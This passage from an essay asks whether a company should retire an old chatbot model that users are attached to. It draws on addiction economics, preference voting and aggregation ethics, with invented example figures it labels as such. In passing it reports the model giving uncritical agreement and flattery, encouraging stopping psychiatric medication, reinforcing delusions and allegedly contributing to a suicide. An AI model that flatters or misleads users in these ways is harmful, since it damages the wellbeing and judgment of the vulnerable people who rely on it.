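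The equation can also help estimate how long a trial without the model should last. If a user's habit faded by 10% a week, an invented figure, 73% of it would remain after three weeks and 28% after twelve. Someone who still missed GPT-4o after three weeks might not have had enough time for the habit to fade.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, agree that smokers look ahead. Using American birth records, they found that mothers smoked less after their state passed a cigarette tax increase but before it took effect. But people who look ahead can still fail to follow their own plans, as when someone intends to quit next month and then puts it off again. Gruber and Köszegi built a model of such smokers and could not distinguish it from Becker and Murphy's with their data.

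The two models nevertheless lead to very different policies. If smokers follow their plans, a tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they don't, it should also reflect the harm they do to their future selves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at about $30 a pack, or 100 times the harm to others. They concluded the best tax could be at least a dollar a pack higher. By the same reasoning, records of how much people used GPT-4o could not show whether they were using it more than they wanted to.

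A better sign is whether people want help using something less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 social media experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers gave one group an optional tool for setting their own daily limits. In that group, 89% used the tool, and social media use fell by 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. The researchers also paid some participants to cut back for three weeks. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used social media 8% less than the others, which suggests that habit matters too.

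From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use on average. The effect varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that applied one discount to all its attached users would therefore be unfair to many of them.

If 31% of people's time on a product is excessive, their loss still shouldn't be discounted by 31%, because they presumably get the least value from the minutes they wish they hadn't spent. Most of the value can be real even when a lot of the use is excessive. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, but cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to their users.

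A company could offer GPT-4o's users a similar tool. Heavy users who asked for limits would show that some of their use was unwanted. The company would have little reason to treat heavy users as addicts if they had the tool, understood it and didn't use it.

### Objections to a discount

Most human bonds have causes that nobody chose. People love their parents because those parents raised them, and make lifelong friends because a school seated them together. Even deliberate selection for likeability doesn't seem to reduce an attachment's weight much. Breeders selected dogs for traits that people like, and few would tell a grieving owner that the loss counts for less for that reason.

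Unlike a dog, GPT-4o can encourage someone to stop taking psychiatric medication. That is a good reason to worry about the model, but it concerns harm. If the company has already included such cases in the model's excess harm, also discounting the users' loss would count them twice. The company should discount the loss only for benefits that were less real than they seemed, such as praise that the user took for an honest opinion.

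Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, challenges Harsanyi's appeal to true preferences. If Jones wants to go to Chicago to see Brown, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles, it makes sense to correct Jones, because going to Chicago was only a means to seeing Brown. Ultimate preferences are for things people want for their own sake. Regan asks why anyone should satisfy the ultimate preferences people would have after ideal reflection when doing so would disappoint the ones they actually have. Answering that people would be happier replaces Harsanyi's goal of satisfying preferences with the goal of happiness. It may also be untrue, since careful thought can leave people with wants that are harder to satisfy.

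Regan still thinks people ought to reflect on what they want, but objects to theories that treat satisfying preferences as the basic good and then favour hypothetical preferences over real ones. This objection leaves a company free to correct someone who relies on GPT-4o for accurate medical advice, but makes it much harder to discount the loss felt by someone who understands the model's faults and simply likes talking to it.

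Another worry is that the company discounting users' attachment usually wants to retire the model, and it can always describe customers as too attached to know what they want. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) warns that companies may treat dependence on their chatbots as a user's failure or an edge case, when it is a predictable result of the design. Keeman and Keeman suggest that research on AI companions supports reading the #keep4o protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but the protest could easily be both.

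OpenAI would be inconsistent if it counted people's liking for GPT-4o in full when measuring growth but discounted it when weighing attachment. User feedback also shaped the newer models' personalities, so people's liking for them has a similar history. A fair procedure would set the test and the size of the discount before anyone saw the results, and apply them to the new model as well as the old one. Someone outside the company should probably run it.

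Many users also gave reasons that have little to do with romance or flattery. Lai found paying customers who said the removal violated their professional autonomy because it took away a tool they had organised their work around. Wu lists accessibility among the public values that users cited but does not count it separately, so it is unclear how many people needed GPT-4o because of a disability.

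Companies can check claims about work more directly than claims about love. A novelist may believe that GPT-4o improves their drafts when it mainly praises them. Editors could test this by comparing drafts written with the old and new models, without knowing which was which. For a user with a disability, the company could check whether they finish the same tasks with the new model, and how long it takes. If the old model does work better for either user, the way OpenAI trained it is no reason to discount their loss.

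### What a company owes people it invited to rely on it

How the attachment formed can also be a reason to do more for users. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that responsibility covers both outcomes and the design of the interactions that form people's preferences. If OpenAI's training and promotion of GPT-4o made people dependent, it seems unfair to leave them to deal with the consequences alone when the company changes its mind.

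American law has moved in this direction for social media. Allcott and colleagues report that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. OpenAI's training of GPT-4o does not by itself show a similar intention. But a company can be responsible for effects it should have foreseen. If one-sided relationships with OpenAI's models were predictable, Altman's admission that the company had not considered them is a weak defence. Naito recommends measuring attachment before and during a model's release, so that a company can act before withdrawing the model becomes too painful or politically impossible.

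The company's promises to users also matter. Harsanyi argues that people should keep promises except in rare cases, such as when keeping one would cause excessive hardship to the promiser or to others. If people could break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good, nobody could plan around them. Users might then hesitate to build a business process, or anything else that takes months, around a model the company might withdraw.

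Regan thinks this is too strict. In one example, two friends agree to have lunch, and one stays in bed with a mild hangover. Regan thinks staying in bed is excusable, and that the other friend was still right to go to the restaurant, because relying on someone requires only a good enough chance that they will turn up. How binding a promise is depends on its importance and the words used.

Altman's assurance about GPT-4o in October 2025 was not a permanent promise, so users could reasonably rely on it for some months, but not for years. The earlier promise of "plenty of notice" was firmer. Serious harm to other users could justify breaking either commitment, even on Harsanyi's stricter view. Low usage is a much weaker excuse, especially for giving only fifteen days' notice, because OpenAI could see usage falling well in advance.

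The strength of the duty also depends on when people became attached. Someone who grew close to GPT-4o while it was the default, without any warning, has a strong claim. Someone who started after October 2025 had a chance to hear that the model harmed some people and might not last. Becker and Murphy's idea of a full price helps explain the difference, because even a perfectly rational user could not take losing the model into account if nobody had told them it was likely.

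### How both arguments can hold

The company's role in causing the attachment can, without contradiction, be a reason to give the loss less weight when deciding whether to keep the model and a reason to hold the company more responsible for helping users if it withdraws the model. Similarly, a doctor who has prescribed a sedative for too long may be right to stop, despite the patient's wish to continue, but still ought to help the patient come off it safely.

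The user in the earlier example loses $560 over three years, $360 in benefit and $200 in grief. If the survey shows that a quarter of the benefit was uncritical agreement, leaving that out reduces the benefit to $270. The grief still counts in full, because it hurts just as much whatever caused it, so the total is $470. If keeping the model costs $500 per attached user, including the harm to others, the company should keep it based on the full figure but withdraw it based on the discounted one. This assumes that keeping the model would prevent the grief rather than postpone it.

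Even on the discounted figure, withdrawal would leave this user $470 worse off. Because the company encouraged the attachment, it should make up for as much of that loss as it can, through a better replacement, practical help or money. It has no duty to find the user another source of flattery. If the user had become equally attached to something the company had no part in, the company would owe them nothing.

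But if the duty applied only when a company withdrew a model, the company would have an incentive to keep a harmful model running to avoid paying. It would therefore also need to be liable for the harm of keeping the model, so that making users dependent was expensive either way.

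## Adding up strong and weak preferences

A company that has estimated its users' losses and the model's excess harm still needs a rule for combining them. A vote among all its users would count weak and strong preferences equally. If nine in ten users slightly prefer a shorter menu of models and the tenth would lose a daily companion, the nine would win. Political theorists use the term *intensity problem* for the question of whether a majority with weak preferences should defeat a minority with strong ones.

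Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, introduce the problem with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of them don't much mind, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is too tired to keep his mind on bridge. If the other three slightly prefer bridge, a vote would make Mr Smith play and be miserable, so most friends would sensibly avoid voting.

The political scientist Robert Dahl raised the same problem for whole democracies in 1956. Casella and Sanchez write in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that Dahl thought a minority should prevail if it really cares intensely and the majority really is indifferent, but not otherwise. He saw no realistic way to write this into a constitution, partly because intensity is hard to observe.

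Voting and adding up values can give opposite results. Suppose one person values keeping a model at 12, and nine people value removing it at 1 each. A vote would remove the model by nine to one, but adding up the values would keep it by 12 to 9. If the one person valued keeping it at only 8, both methods would remove it, so strong feelings alone are not enough to justify overruling a majority.

Posner and Weyl (2015) give a larger version in *Voting Squared*. A town is deciding whether to build a park. The park would be worth $100 each to 10,000 people, and 11,000 others would each pay $2 to avoid it. The majority can block the park, and the town would then lose a net benefit of $978,000.

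### Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare

The 12-to-9 result depends on adding one person's gain to other people's losses. Harsanyi, who wanted to satisfy people's true preferences, gave two main arguments for this kind of addition.

In his better-known argument, you choose a policy as if you had an equal chance of being anyone it affects. Here, keeping the model would give you a one-in-ten chance of gaining 12 and a nine-in-ten chance of losing 1. Your expected gain is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, which favours keeping the model. The expected gain is the total gain divided by the number of people, so both measures favour the same option whenever the options affect the same number of people.

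Harsanyi also proved a theorem, published in 1955, which assumes that each person chooses between gambles consistently, or in economists' terms, maximises expected utility. It assumes that whoever decides for the group does the same, and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the group is. The group must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone the same weight requires a further argument that the individual scales are comparable and that each person counts equally.

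The equal-chance argument fits a chatbot unusually well because most users don't know whether it will harm them, so they actually face the gamble the argument describes. It fits less well for someone with a history of psychosis, whose risk is higher and who may know it. Some people also think it would be wrong to risk one person's life for small benefits to others, however low the risk.

### Comparing intensity between people

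The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could prove that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He told a story about a Brahmin who rejected utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but thought science could not settle their disagreement.

We can learn from someone's choices how they rank gambles, but those choices do not fix the size of the unit on their scale. In the small example, if we halved every number on the attached user's scale, we would predict exactly the same choices, but the model would be worth 6 to them instead of 12. The sum would then favour removal by 9 to 6.

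Kenneth Arrow, another economist, shared this doubt and looked at what a group could do with rankings alone. Suppose a company's users fall into three equal groups:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw |
| One third | Restrict | Withdraw | Keep |
| One third | Withdraw | Keep | Restrict |

The last group might want the model gone but think that everyone should have access if it stays. Two thirds of users then prefer keeping to restricting, two thirds prefer restricting to withdrawing, and two thirds prefer withdrawing to keeping, so each option loses a majority vote to another. In 1951 Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, any method based only on rankings must break at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result. Posner and Weyl point out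 that the theorem does not cover methods that also use the intensity of preferences. A company therefore does not get a neutral method by refusing to compare intensities.

Harsanyi thought that people can compare the strength of different people's preferences by imagining themselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes. Parents do this when they decide which child needs their attention more. Casella and Sanchez concede that the problem has no fully satisfactory answer, but they agree with Dahl, who wrote that "we must guess intelligently about such things".

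Some economists put everyone's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, so that nobody gains influence by using larger numbers. This does not show how strongly people feel about a single yes-or-no question. If the only options are keeping and removing the model, everyone scores their preferred option at 1 and the other at 0, and adding the scores gives the same result as a majority vote. The company would have to ask about several issues at once to learn anything about intensity.

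With chatbots, the extreme cases are easy to compare. Hardly anyone doubts that a psychotic breakdown is worse than having to scroll past an old model in a menu. It is harder to compare one user's grief with another's disrupted work. A company can make this easier by asking both users how much risk of the same crisis, such as a psychotic breakdown, they would accept to keep the model, but they may not dread that crisis equally.

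### Storable votes and quadratic voting

The Spartans had a voting method that took account of how strongly people felt. The assembly shouted for each proposal, and judges shut inside a nearby house decided which shout was loudest. A small group that cared a lot could outshout a larger one that did not, but people could also exaggerate how much they cared by shouting louder. Modern proposals are meant to prevent this by requiring people to give something up for extra influence.

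With *storable votes*, each person votes on several issues and chooses where to use extra votes. In the simplest version, everyone has one ordinary vote per issue and one bonus vote. If you use the bonus vote on an issue you care little about, you cannot use it on one that matters more to you.

With *quadratic voting*, people buy votes, and the price is the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The organisers then share the money equally among all the voters.

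The square makes the number of votes proportional to intensity. Suppose a voter would gain *u* if their side won, and believes that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. Buying *v* votes then gives them:

expected gain = p × u × v − v²

Each extra vote is worth *p × u*, while the cost of a little more voting power rises in step with the votes already bought, at a rate of *2v*. The voter should stop when the two are equal:

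v = (p × u) ÷ 2

Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. In the small example, the attached user would buy 12 votes for each vote that every other user bought, and the model would be kept by 12 votes to 9.

Other prices do not have this effect. If every vote cost $1 and raised the chance of winning by one percentage point, someone with $1,000 at stake would buy many, since each would be worth $10 to them, while someone with $50 at stake would buy none, since each would be worth only 50 cents. Twenty-one people with $50 at stake would together have more at stake than the first person, but they would still lose. If the total price were the cube of the number of votes, someone who cared 100 times as much would buy only 10 times as many, and intense minorities would have too little influence.

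Posner and Weyl consider a project that affects three groups of ten people. Each person would gain $1,600 in the first group, lose $800 in the second and lose $400 in the third. If everyone thinks a vote has a one-in-100 chance of deciding the result, they buy 8, 4 and 2 votes each, respectively. For every three people, one from each group, the vote is 8 to 6 in favor and the net gain is $400, so the project passes even though two thirds of the people oppose it.

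The method works only if voters have roughly the same idea of how likely a vote is to matter. This is more plausible in a large electorate than in a group of ten where one person knows they care far more than the others. Posner and Weyl cite simulations in which groups of a few dozen almost always reached an efficient result.

Paying with real money also gives rich people more influence. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version that avoids this by giving everyone the same number of credits. But how people spend their credits shows only how much they care about an issue compared with the others on the ballot. Suppose two people each have 100 credits and care equally about GPT-4o. One cares about nothing else and can buy 10 votes to keep it. The other cares just as much about three other issues, spends 25 credits on each of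 the four, and has only 5 votes for GPT-4o. An attached user with few other interests would therefore have more influence than an equally attached user with many.

### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested both methods on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important each was to them. The researchers then randomly assigned them to storable votes or a simplified form of quadratic voting.

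In the simplified version, people chose between four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each, or one worth 2. Concentrating their votes gave them more influence on one proposition but less in total.

Both methods gave the same result as a majority vote on all four propositions. The immigration proposition came closest to changing, failing by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Since one election shows little about how a method usually performs, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections from each group by repeatedly drawing participants at random. They also tried several assumptions about how people would use their votes.

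The table gives averages across those assumptions. The middle columns show the share of the available benefit that each method achieved. A score of 0% is no better than deciding at random, and 100% means the side with more points always won.

| Method | Benefit captured | Benefit captured by majority voting in the same group | Simulations in which a minority won at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | 85% | 71% | 35% |
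| Quadratic voting | 98% | 94% | 30% |

The results are encouraging, but the average gains were not statistically significant. In Casella and Sanchez's simulations using participants' actual votes, some minority victories left people worse off overall. This happened in 28% of the simulations that the minority won under storable votes, and in 36% under quadratic voting. This may be partly because people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, although according to the theory only 24% should have.

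Majority voting already did well on these propositions, so a better method could add little. The gain could be larger for a chatbot, where a very small group may care far more than everyone else. But getting that gain would require a vote in which the right people took part and each voted once.

### Why ChatGPT's users could not settle it by voting

People with several accounts could cheat. With one account and 100 credits, a user gets 10 votes. If they could split the same credits evenly among four accounts, they would get 5 votes from each, or 20 in total. In general, splitting a budget evenly among *n* accounts multiplies the votes by the square root of *n*. If the company instead gave every account its own 100 credits, four accounts would have 40 votes.

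Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied this problem in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. They proved that a fixed fee per account does not solve it, because an attacker's votes still grow in proportion to their money, while an honest person's grow only with the square root of theirs. They estimated that an attacker could win a $300 million vote in one organisation under quadratic voting for about $75,000. OpenAI's problem would be smaller because it has payment details and could check identities, but it would have to make those checks before it could trust the result.

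Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. One person must spend 100 credits to cast 10 votes, but ten friends can cast one each for 10 credits in total. People can also trade votes. Suppose one user wants to save GPT-4o, another wants to save a different model, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each can cast 10 votes for their favourite. If both spend 50 credits on each model, each model gets about 14 votes. The #keep4o campaign was already organised across thousands of accounts, and its members could do this without breaking any rules.

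Even a perfectly secure vote would leave out many of the people the model harms. Some have died, and others, such as the victims of a violent user, have never used ChatGPT. People who will be harmed next year don't know it yet, and someone with a delusion may vote to keep the model that is reinforcing it. Austin Gordon would presumably have spent his credits on keeping GPT-4o.

Quadratic voting could still be useful as a survey method. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to give their views on ten policies in one of three ways. One group used an ordinary support–oppose scale, another used the scale plus a question about personal importance, and a third divided 100 credits among the policies, where n votes for or against a policy used n² credits. Participants could then donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning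 on gun control or immigration. The quadratic answers predicted these donations better than the ordinary scale did. Adding the importance question improved the scale's predictions less consistently.

A company could give a random sample of users 100 credits to divide among ten possible changes to its product, including keeping the old model. False accounts and organised campaigns would matter much less because the company would choose whom to ask. The answers would help it find the users who care strongly, but they would not show whether two people who each spent 9 credits cared equally, as Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge.

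### The welfare sum for keeping a model

If the company accepts Harsanyi's argument for adding up welfare, it can put its estimates together like this:

net benefit of keeping the model for a year = N(b − d) − F − E

- **N** is the number of attached users.
- **b** is the average benefit each of them keeps because the model stays, compared with what they would use instead.
- **d** is the average excess harm each of them suffers.
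- **F** is the fixed cost of keeping the model, in money and staff time.
- **E** is the harm to everyone else, including casual users of the model and people who have never used the product.

The company should keep the model if the result is positive. The sum leaves out subscription fees because the company gains exactly what the user pays. Grief at losing the model belongs in *b* only if keeping the model would prevent it, not just postpone it.

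The number of attached users does not affect whether *N(b − d)* is positive or negative. If each user gains $100 a year and suffers $50 of excess harm, the model does $15 million of good for 300,000 users and $150,000 of good for 3,000. If the gain were $50 and the harm $100, the model would be bad for its users on average, and more users would increase the total harm. OpenAI's 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who used it. The figure matters because a small group may not gain enough to cover the fixed cost.

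When the company does not know *b*, it can calculate the *break-even loss*, the average loss per attached user at which keeping and withdrawing the model come out equal:

break-even loss = d + (F + E) ÷ N

It then has to judge only whether the real loss is above or below that figure, which is much easier than estimating it exactly.

Posner and Weyl use the same approach for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California in 2008 with 52% of the vote. They guess that the right to marry was worth $100,000 to a same-sex couple and $20,000 to a single gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender voter, or $57 billion in all. Among everyone else, supporters of the ban outnumbered opponents by roughly 3 million, so the ban would have had to be worth $18,750 to each of those 3 million people to outweigh this loss. Posner and Weyl find this hard to believe, since it is almost a third of the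 median household income. They mistakenly apply the share of households with a same-sex couple to the whole population. Applying it to the state's households, of which there are about 12.5 million, lowers the break-even figure to roughly $13,000, which is still implausibly high. The conclusion of a break-even calculation can hold despite rough inputs if the result is far enough from any realistic value.

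### Break-even for alosetron

Alosetron is a drug for irritable bowel syndrome that relieves pain and diarrhoea but can cause *ischaemic colitis*, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel. Its maker withdrew it and later brought it back with restrictions. In *Using the Incremental Net Benefit Framework for Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis*, Lynd, Najafzadeh and colleagues simulated a year of treatment and compared it with a placebo. They measured benefit and harm in the same unit, years of life adjusted for how patients value their health.

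Treating 1,000 patients for a year produced a net benefit of 34.1 of these years, or about 12 days per patient. This figure corresponds to *b − d* because it subtracts the drug's harm to patients. When Lynd and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, the average fell to 30.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.9 to 45.4.

The result varied with how ill people were to begin with:

| Symptoms before treatment | Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 95% confidence interval |
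|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18.0 | −0.6 to 36.2 |
| Moderate | 30.0 | 17.1 to 43.4 |
| Severe | 36.0 | 23.5 to 48.8 |

Patients with severe symptoms gained twice as much from the drug as those with mild symptoms, who may have had no net benefit. But with a chatbot, the people who gain most may also face the greatest risk.

A break-even calculation shows how much worse the drug's risks would have to be to change the answer. The consumer group Public Citizen lists two estimates by the US Food and Drug Administration, of 14.7 and 18.3 cases of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patients a year. In the worst case, the simulation left out colitis altogether and the higher estimate is right. Each case would then have to take away 34.1 ÷ 18.3, or about 1.9 years of healthy life, to cancel the whole benefit. A young patient's death from colitis would take away far more than that, and a case with a quick recovery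 far less.

Another way is to count the patients who benefit for each one harmed. The review *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome* reports that doctors must treat eight patients for one more to get relief from pain, and that about 1 in 800 develops colitis. So about 100 patients get relief for each case of colitis, and the benefit equals the harm if one patient's relief is worth a hundredth of a case. The FDA's higher estimate is that one patient in 55 develops colitis each year. At that rate, only about seven patients get relief for each case, and a year of relief would have to be worth a seventh of a case.

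The break-even figure is therefore about 14 times as high with one risk estimate as with the other, though the two estimates are not strictly comparable because the 1 in 800 figure doesn't specify a time period. Public Citizen objected to a similar estimate by the manufacturer, 1 in 700, partly because it included trials in which some patients took only a single dose. A company that counted everyone who had used GPT-4o even once would likewise understate the risk to people who used it every day.

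### Break-even for GPT-4o

Nobody has published the figures needed to do this properly for GPT-4o, so every input below is an assumption. The table shows which assumptions would change the decision. It counts all 300,000 daily users in the earlier example as attached.

| Assumption | Favours keeping | Middle | Favours withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users (N) | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
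| Extra crises per 10,000 users a year | 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| Loss from one crisis | $100,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Average excess harm per user a year (d) | $5 | $50 | $1,000 |
| Fixed cost a year (F) | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Harm to others a year (E) | None | $1 million | $10 million |
| **Break-even loss per user, a year** | **$22** | **$87** | **$1,100** |
| **Break-even loss per user, a month** | **$1.80** | **$7.20** | **$92** |

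The lowest value for a crisis comes from the invented survey answers discussed earlier. Those users would pay up to $24 a month ($288 a year) to keep GPT-4o, or accept an extra 3-in-1,000 risk of a crisis, which implies that they treat a crisis as a loss of about $96,000 ($288 ÷ 0.003). The other two values are higher in case people underestimate how bad a crisis would be, including the chance that it would kill them. The figures for harm to others are based on $10 million per death, with a one-in-ten chance of one extra death a year in the middle column and one extra death every year in the last.

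If GPT-4o is worth $24 a month to its attached users on average, the company should keep it under the first two sets of assumptions and withdraw it under the third. Most of the difference comes from excess harm. Between the first and last columns, *d* rises by $995, while fixed costs and harm to others together add $83 per user.

The number of attached users can also change the answer. If only a tenth of the 300,000 were attached and the other middle assumptions stayed the same, the break-even loss would rise to $417 a year, or about $35 a month, and the company should withdraw the model. At a loss of $24 a month, about 46,000 attached users would be enough to justify keeping it. That is 0.005% of 900 million weekly users, far below the 0.1% that OpenAI cited. But if excess harm were $1,000 per user, no number of users would be enough.

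The case for keeping GPT-4o is weaker if its replacement is better. In the invented survey, GPT-4o's advantage over a successor tuned to its style was $10 a month, still above the middle break-even figure of $7.20. If the company also excluded the value users placed on uncritical agreement, the advantage would fall to $4, and the company should withdraw the model. Excluding that value with the ordinary successor would leave an advantage of $18 a month, so neither change alone would alter the decision.

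The company can also calculate how harmful the model would have to be to justify withdrawing it. With the middle assumptions and the ordinary successor, keeping GPT-4o is worthwhile unless it causes more than about 10 extra crises per 10,000 attached users a year. With the tuned successor, and uncritical agreement counted in full, the limit is about 3. For comparison, between 2 and 3 in 10,000 people develop a psychotic disorder in an ordinary year, though a crisis here could also be a suicide attempt. On these numbers, a company would need evidence of a large effect to justify withdrawal unless it had built a good replacement, in which case evidence of a much smaller effect would be enough.

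## Whether many small losses can outweigh a few grave ones

The break-even calculation puts a death on the same scale as a few dollars' worth of enjoyment. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, just over a million people gaining $10 each would outweigh it. Many philosophers think a company shouldn't reason this way, however carefully it measures the gains. Some reject adding up losses across people altogether, while others allow it only when the losses are similar enough in seriousness.

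### Comparing people one at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denied that suffering adds up across people. If everyone in a crowded room has a minor headache, that doesn't mean anyone has a migraine. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) describes Taurek's best-known example, a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. On the usual reading, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, think he argued for something weaker, though they agree that equal chances mattered most to him.

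For a product with hundreds of millions of users, tossing a coin to decide whether to keep a model seems reckless if one person would die without it and 500 would die because of it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also compares people one at a time, but reaches less extreme conclusions. According to his theory, *contractualism*, an action is right only if we can justify it to everyone it affects. In an example that Politika retells, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon would rescue Jones no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's. When the strongest complaints on both sides are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so he would give the drug to the five.

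Strict one-to-one comparison still has odd results when the complaints are close but unequal. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that it would require us to save one person from two broken legs rather than a million people from one broken leg each. Scanlon has also become less sure of his approach. He wrote in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that his two main contributions to this tradition, including his specific moral theory, "may well have been mistakes".

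### The relevant-claims view

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a compromise between adding everything up and adding nothing. His *relevant-claims view* has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
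4. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right option is the one that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Paralysis of the legs is serious enough to weigh against a death, so if enough people would be paralyzed, we should prevent that instead of saving one life. No number of day-long mild headaches could justify letting someone die, because each headache is too minor to weigh against a death.

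The difficult step is deciding which weaker claims are relevant. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, suggests imagining that you have the weaker claim and care about yourself as much as morality permits. The claim is relevant if you could then put it ahead of the stronger one. Most people would accept that when your money could save a stranger's life, you may spend it to avoid your own paralysis but not to avoid a headache.

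Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, in which 64% gave this combination of answers. Another 31% would always save the life, and only 4% thought that enough cases of either condition could outweigh it. Most participants were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks. But the public reacted similarly in 1990, when Oregon officials ranked treatments for the state's Medicaid programme by cost-effectiveness. People were outraged that capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal.

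### A slight convenience against a serious loss

Suppose removing GPT-4o from the menu would be worth ten cents a year to each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. That adds up to $90 million a year. If 300,000 attached users would each lose $288 a year, as in the invented survey, their total loss would be $86.4 million. Someone who simply added up the gains and losses would remove the model.

On the relevant-claims view, the ten-cent gains don't count if any attached user's loss is serious enough. Scanlon would agree that nobody could reasonably insist on a shorter menu if it took away a stranger's only effective help with chronic pain. The view protects an attached minority much better than the welfare sum does, because the number of people who would enjoy a tidier app makes no difference.

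The protection covers only serious losses. A user who likes GPT-4o's jokes has only a slight claim, and the company can add up slight claims on both sides. OpenAI's stated reason for retiring the model, focus, could also involve more than convenience. If the engineers who maintained GPT-4o would otherwise work on better ways to detect suicidal users, the competing claims are about people's lives.

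The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that public health systems treat many minor ailments, which this view seems to forbid while anyone is dying. Voorhoeve replied that some minor ailments become serious, and that people may be willing to pay more for a health service that covers them. In that case, treating colds does not take money from dying patients. Similarly, small improvements for the majority may bring in the subscriptions that pay for everything else. A company could justify such improvements this way, but it would need to show that they help pay for the things that matter more.

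### Grief against a death

Suppose that withdrawing a model would save one life and cause 300,000 people to grieve. The grief of that many people could outweigh the death if grief for a chatbot is serious enough to be weighed against a death, but otherwise no number of grieving people would be enough.

The Replika users in an earlier study expected to mourn the app somewhat less than a pet. Many people would think it wrong to let a stranger die to keep a pet, which suggests that most grief for a chatbot should not be weighed against a death either. The relevant-claims view therefore probably favours withdrawing the model.

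Some attached users might lose much more than average. If 1% of all attached users would fall into a long, disabling depression, those 3,000 people may have relevant claims, and their number would matter. Anyone the withdrawal would put at risk of suicide has as strong a claim as the person it would save. A company therefore can't dismiss attached users as a group just because most of them would recover.

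Voorhoeve designed his test for public spending on naturally occurring illness. A company that keeps supplying a dangerous model contributes to the death, which probably weakens the attached users' position. People may be entitled to keep their own medicine when a stranger needs it, but it's harder to see why they could demand that a company keep selling them something that kills someone else.

### A life saved against a life lost

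Brandon Estrella says GPT-4o talked him out of suicide, while Austin Gordon's family says it contributed to his suicide. Both claims concern a person's life, so neither can make the other irrelevant. Taurek would give each side an equal chance. On Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views, the company should save the greater number of people.

To do that, it would again have to compare the model with its replacement. Suppose a company has ten credible reports of rescue and thinks there is a 20% chance in each case that the newer model would have failed. It also knows of five deaths and thinks there is a 50% chance in each case that the person would have lived with the newer model. Compared with the newer model, the older one has then saved two lives and lost two and a half, on average. If the newer model's chance of failing were 30%, the older one would have saved three lives, more than it lost.

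Some people would break a tie in favour of withdrawing the model, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. But taking away something a person relies on to stay alive is also an act, so this distinction may not help much.

### The charge of inconsistency

Critics argue that anyone who denies that enough headaches can outweigh a death will contradict themselves. Norcross (1998) starts from two judgements that most people accept. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. It is also better for those people to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. Together, these judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches.

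We can accept this conclusion and still think we should save the life. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, separates which outcome is better from what we ought to do. Preventing the headaches might produce more good overall and still wrong the person who dies.

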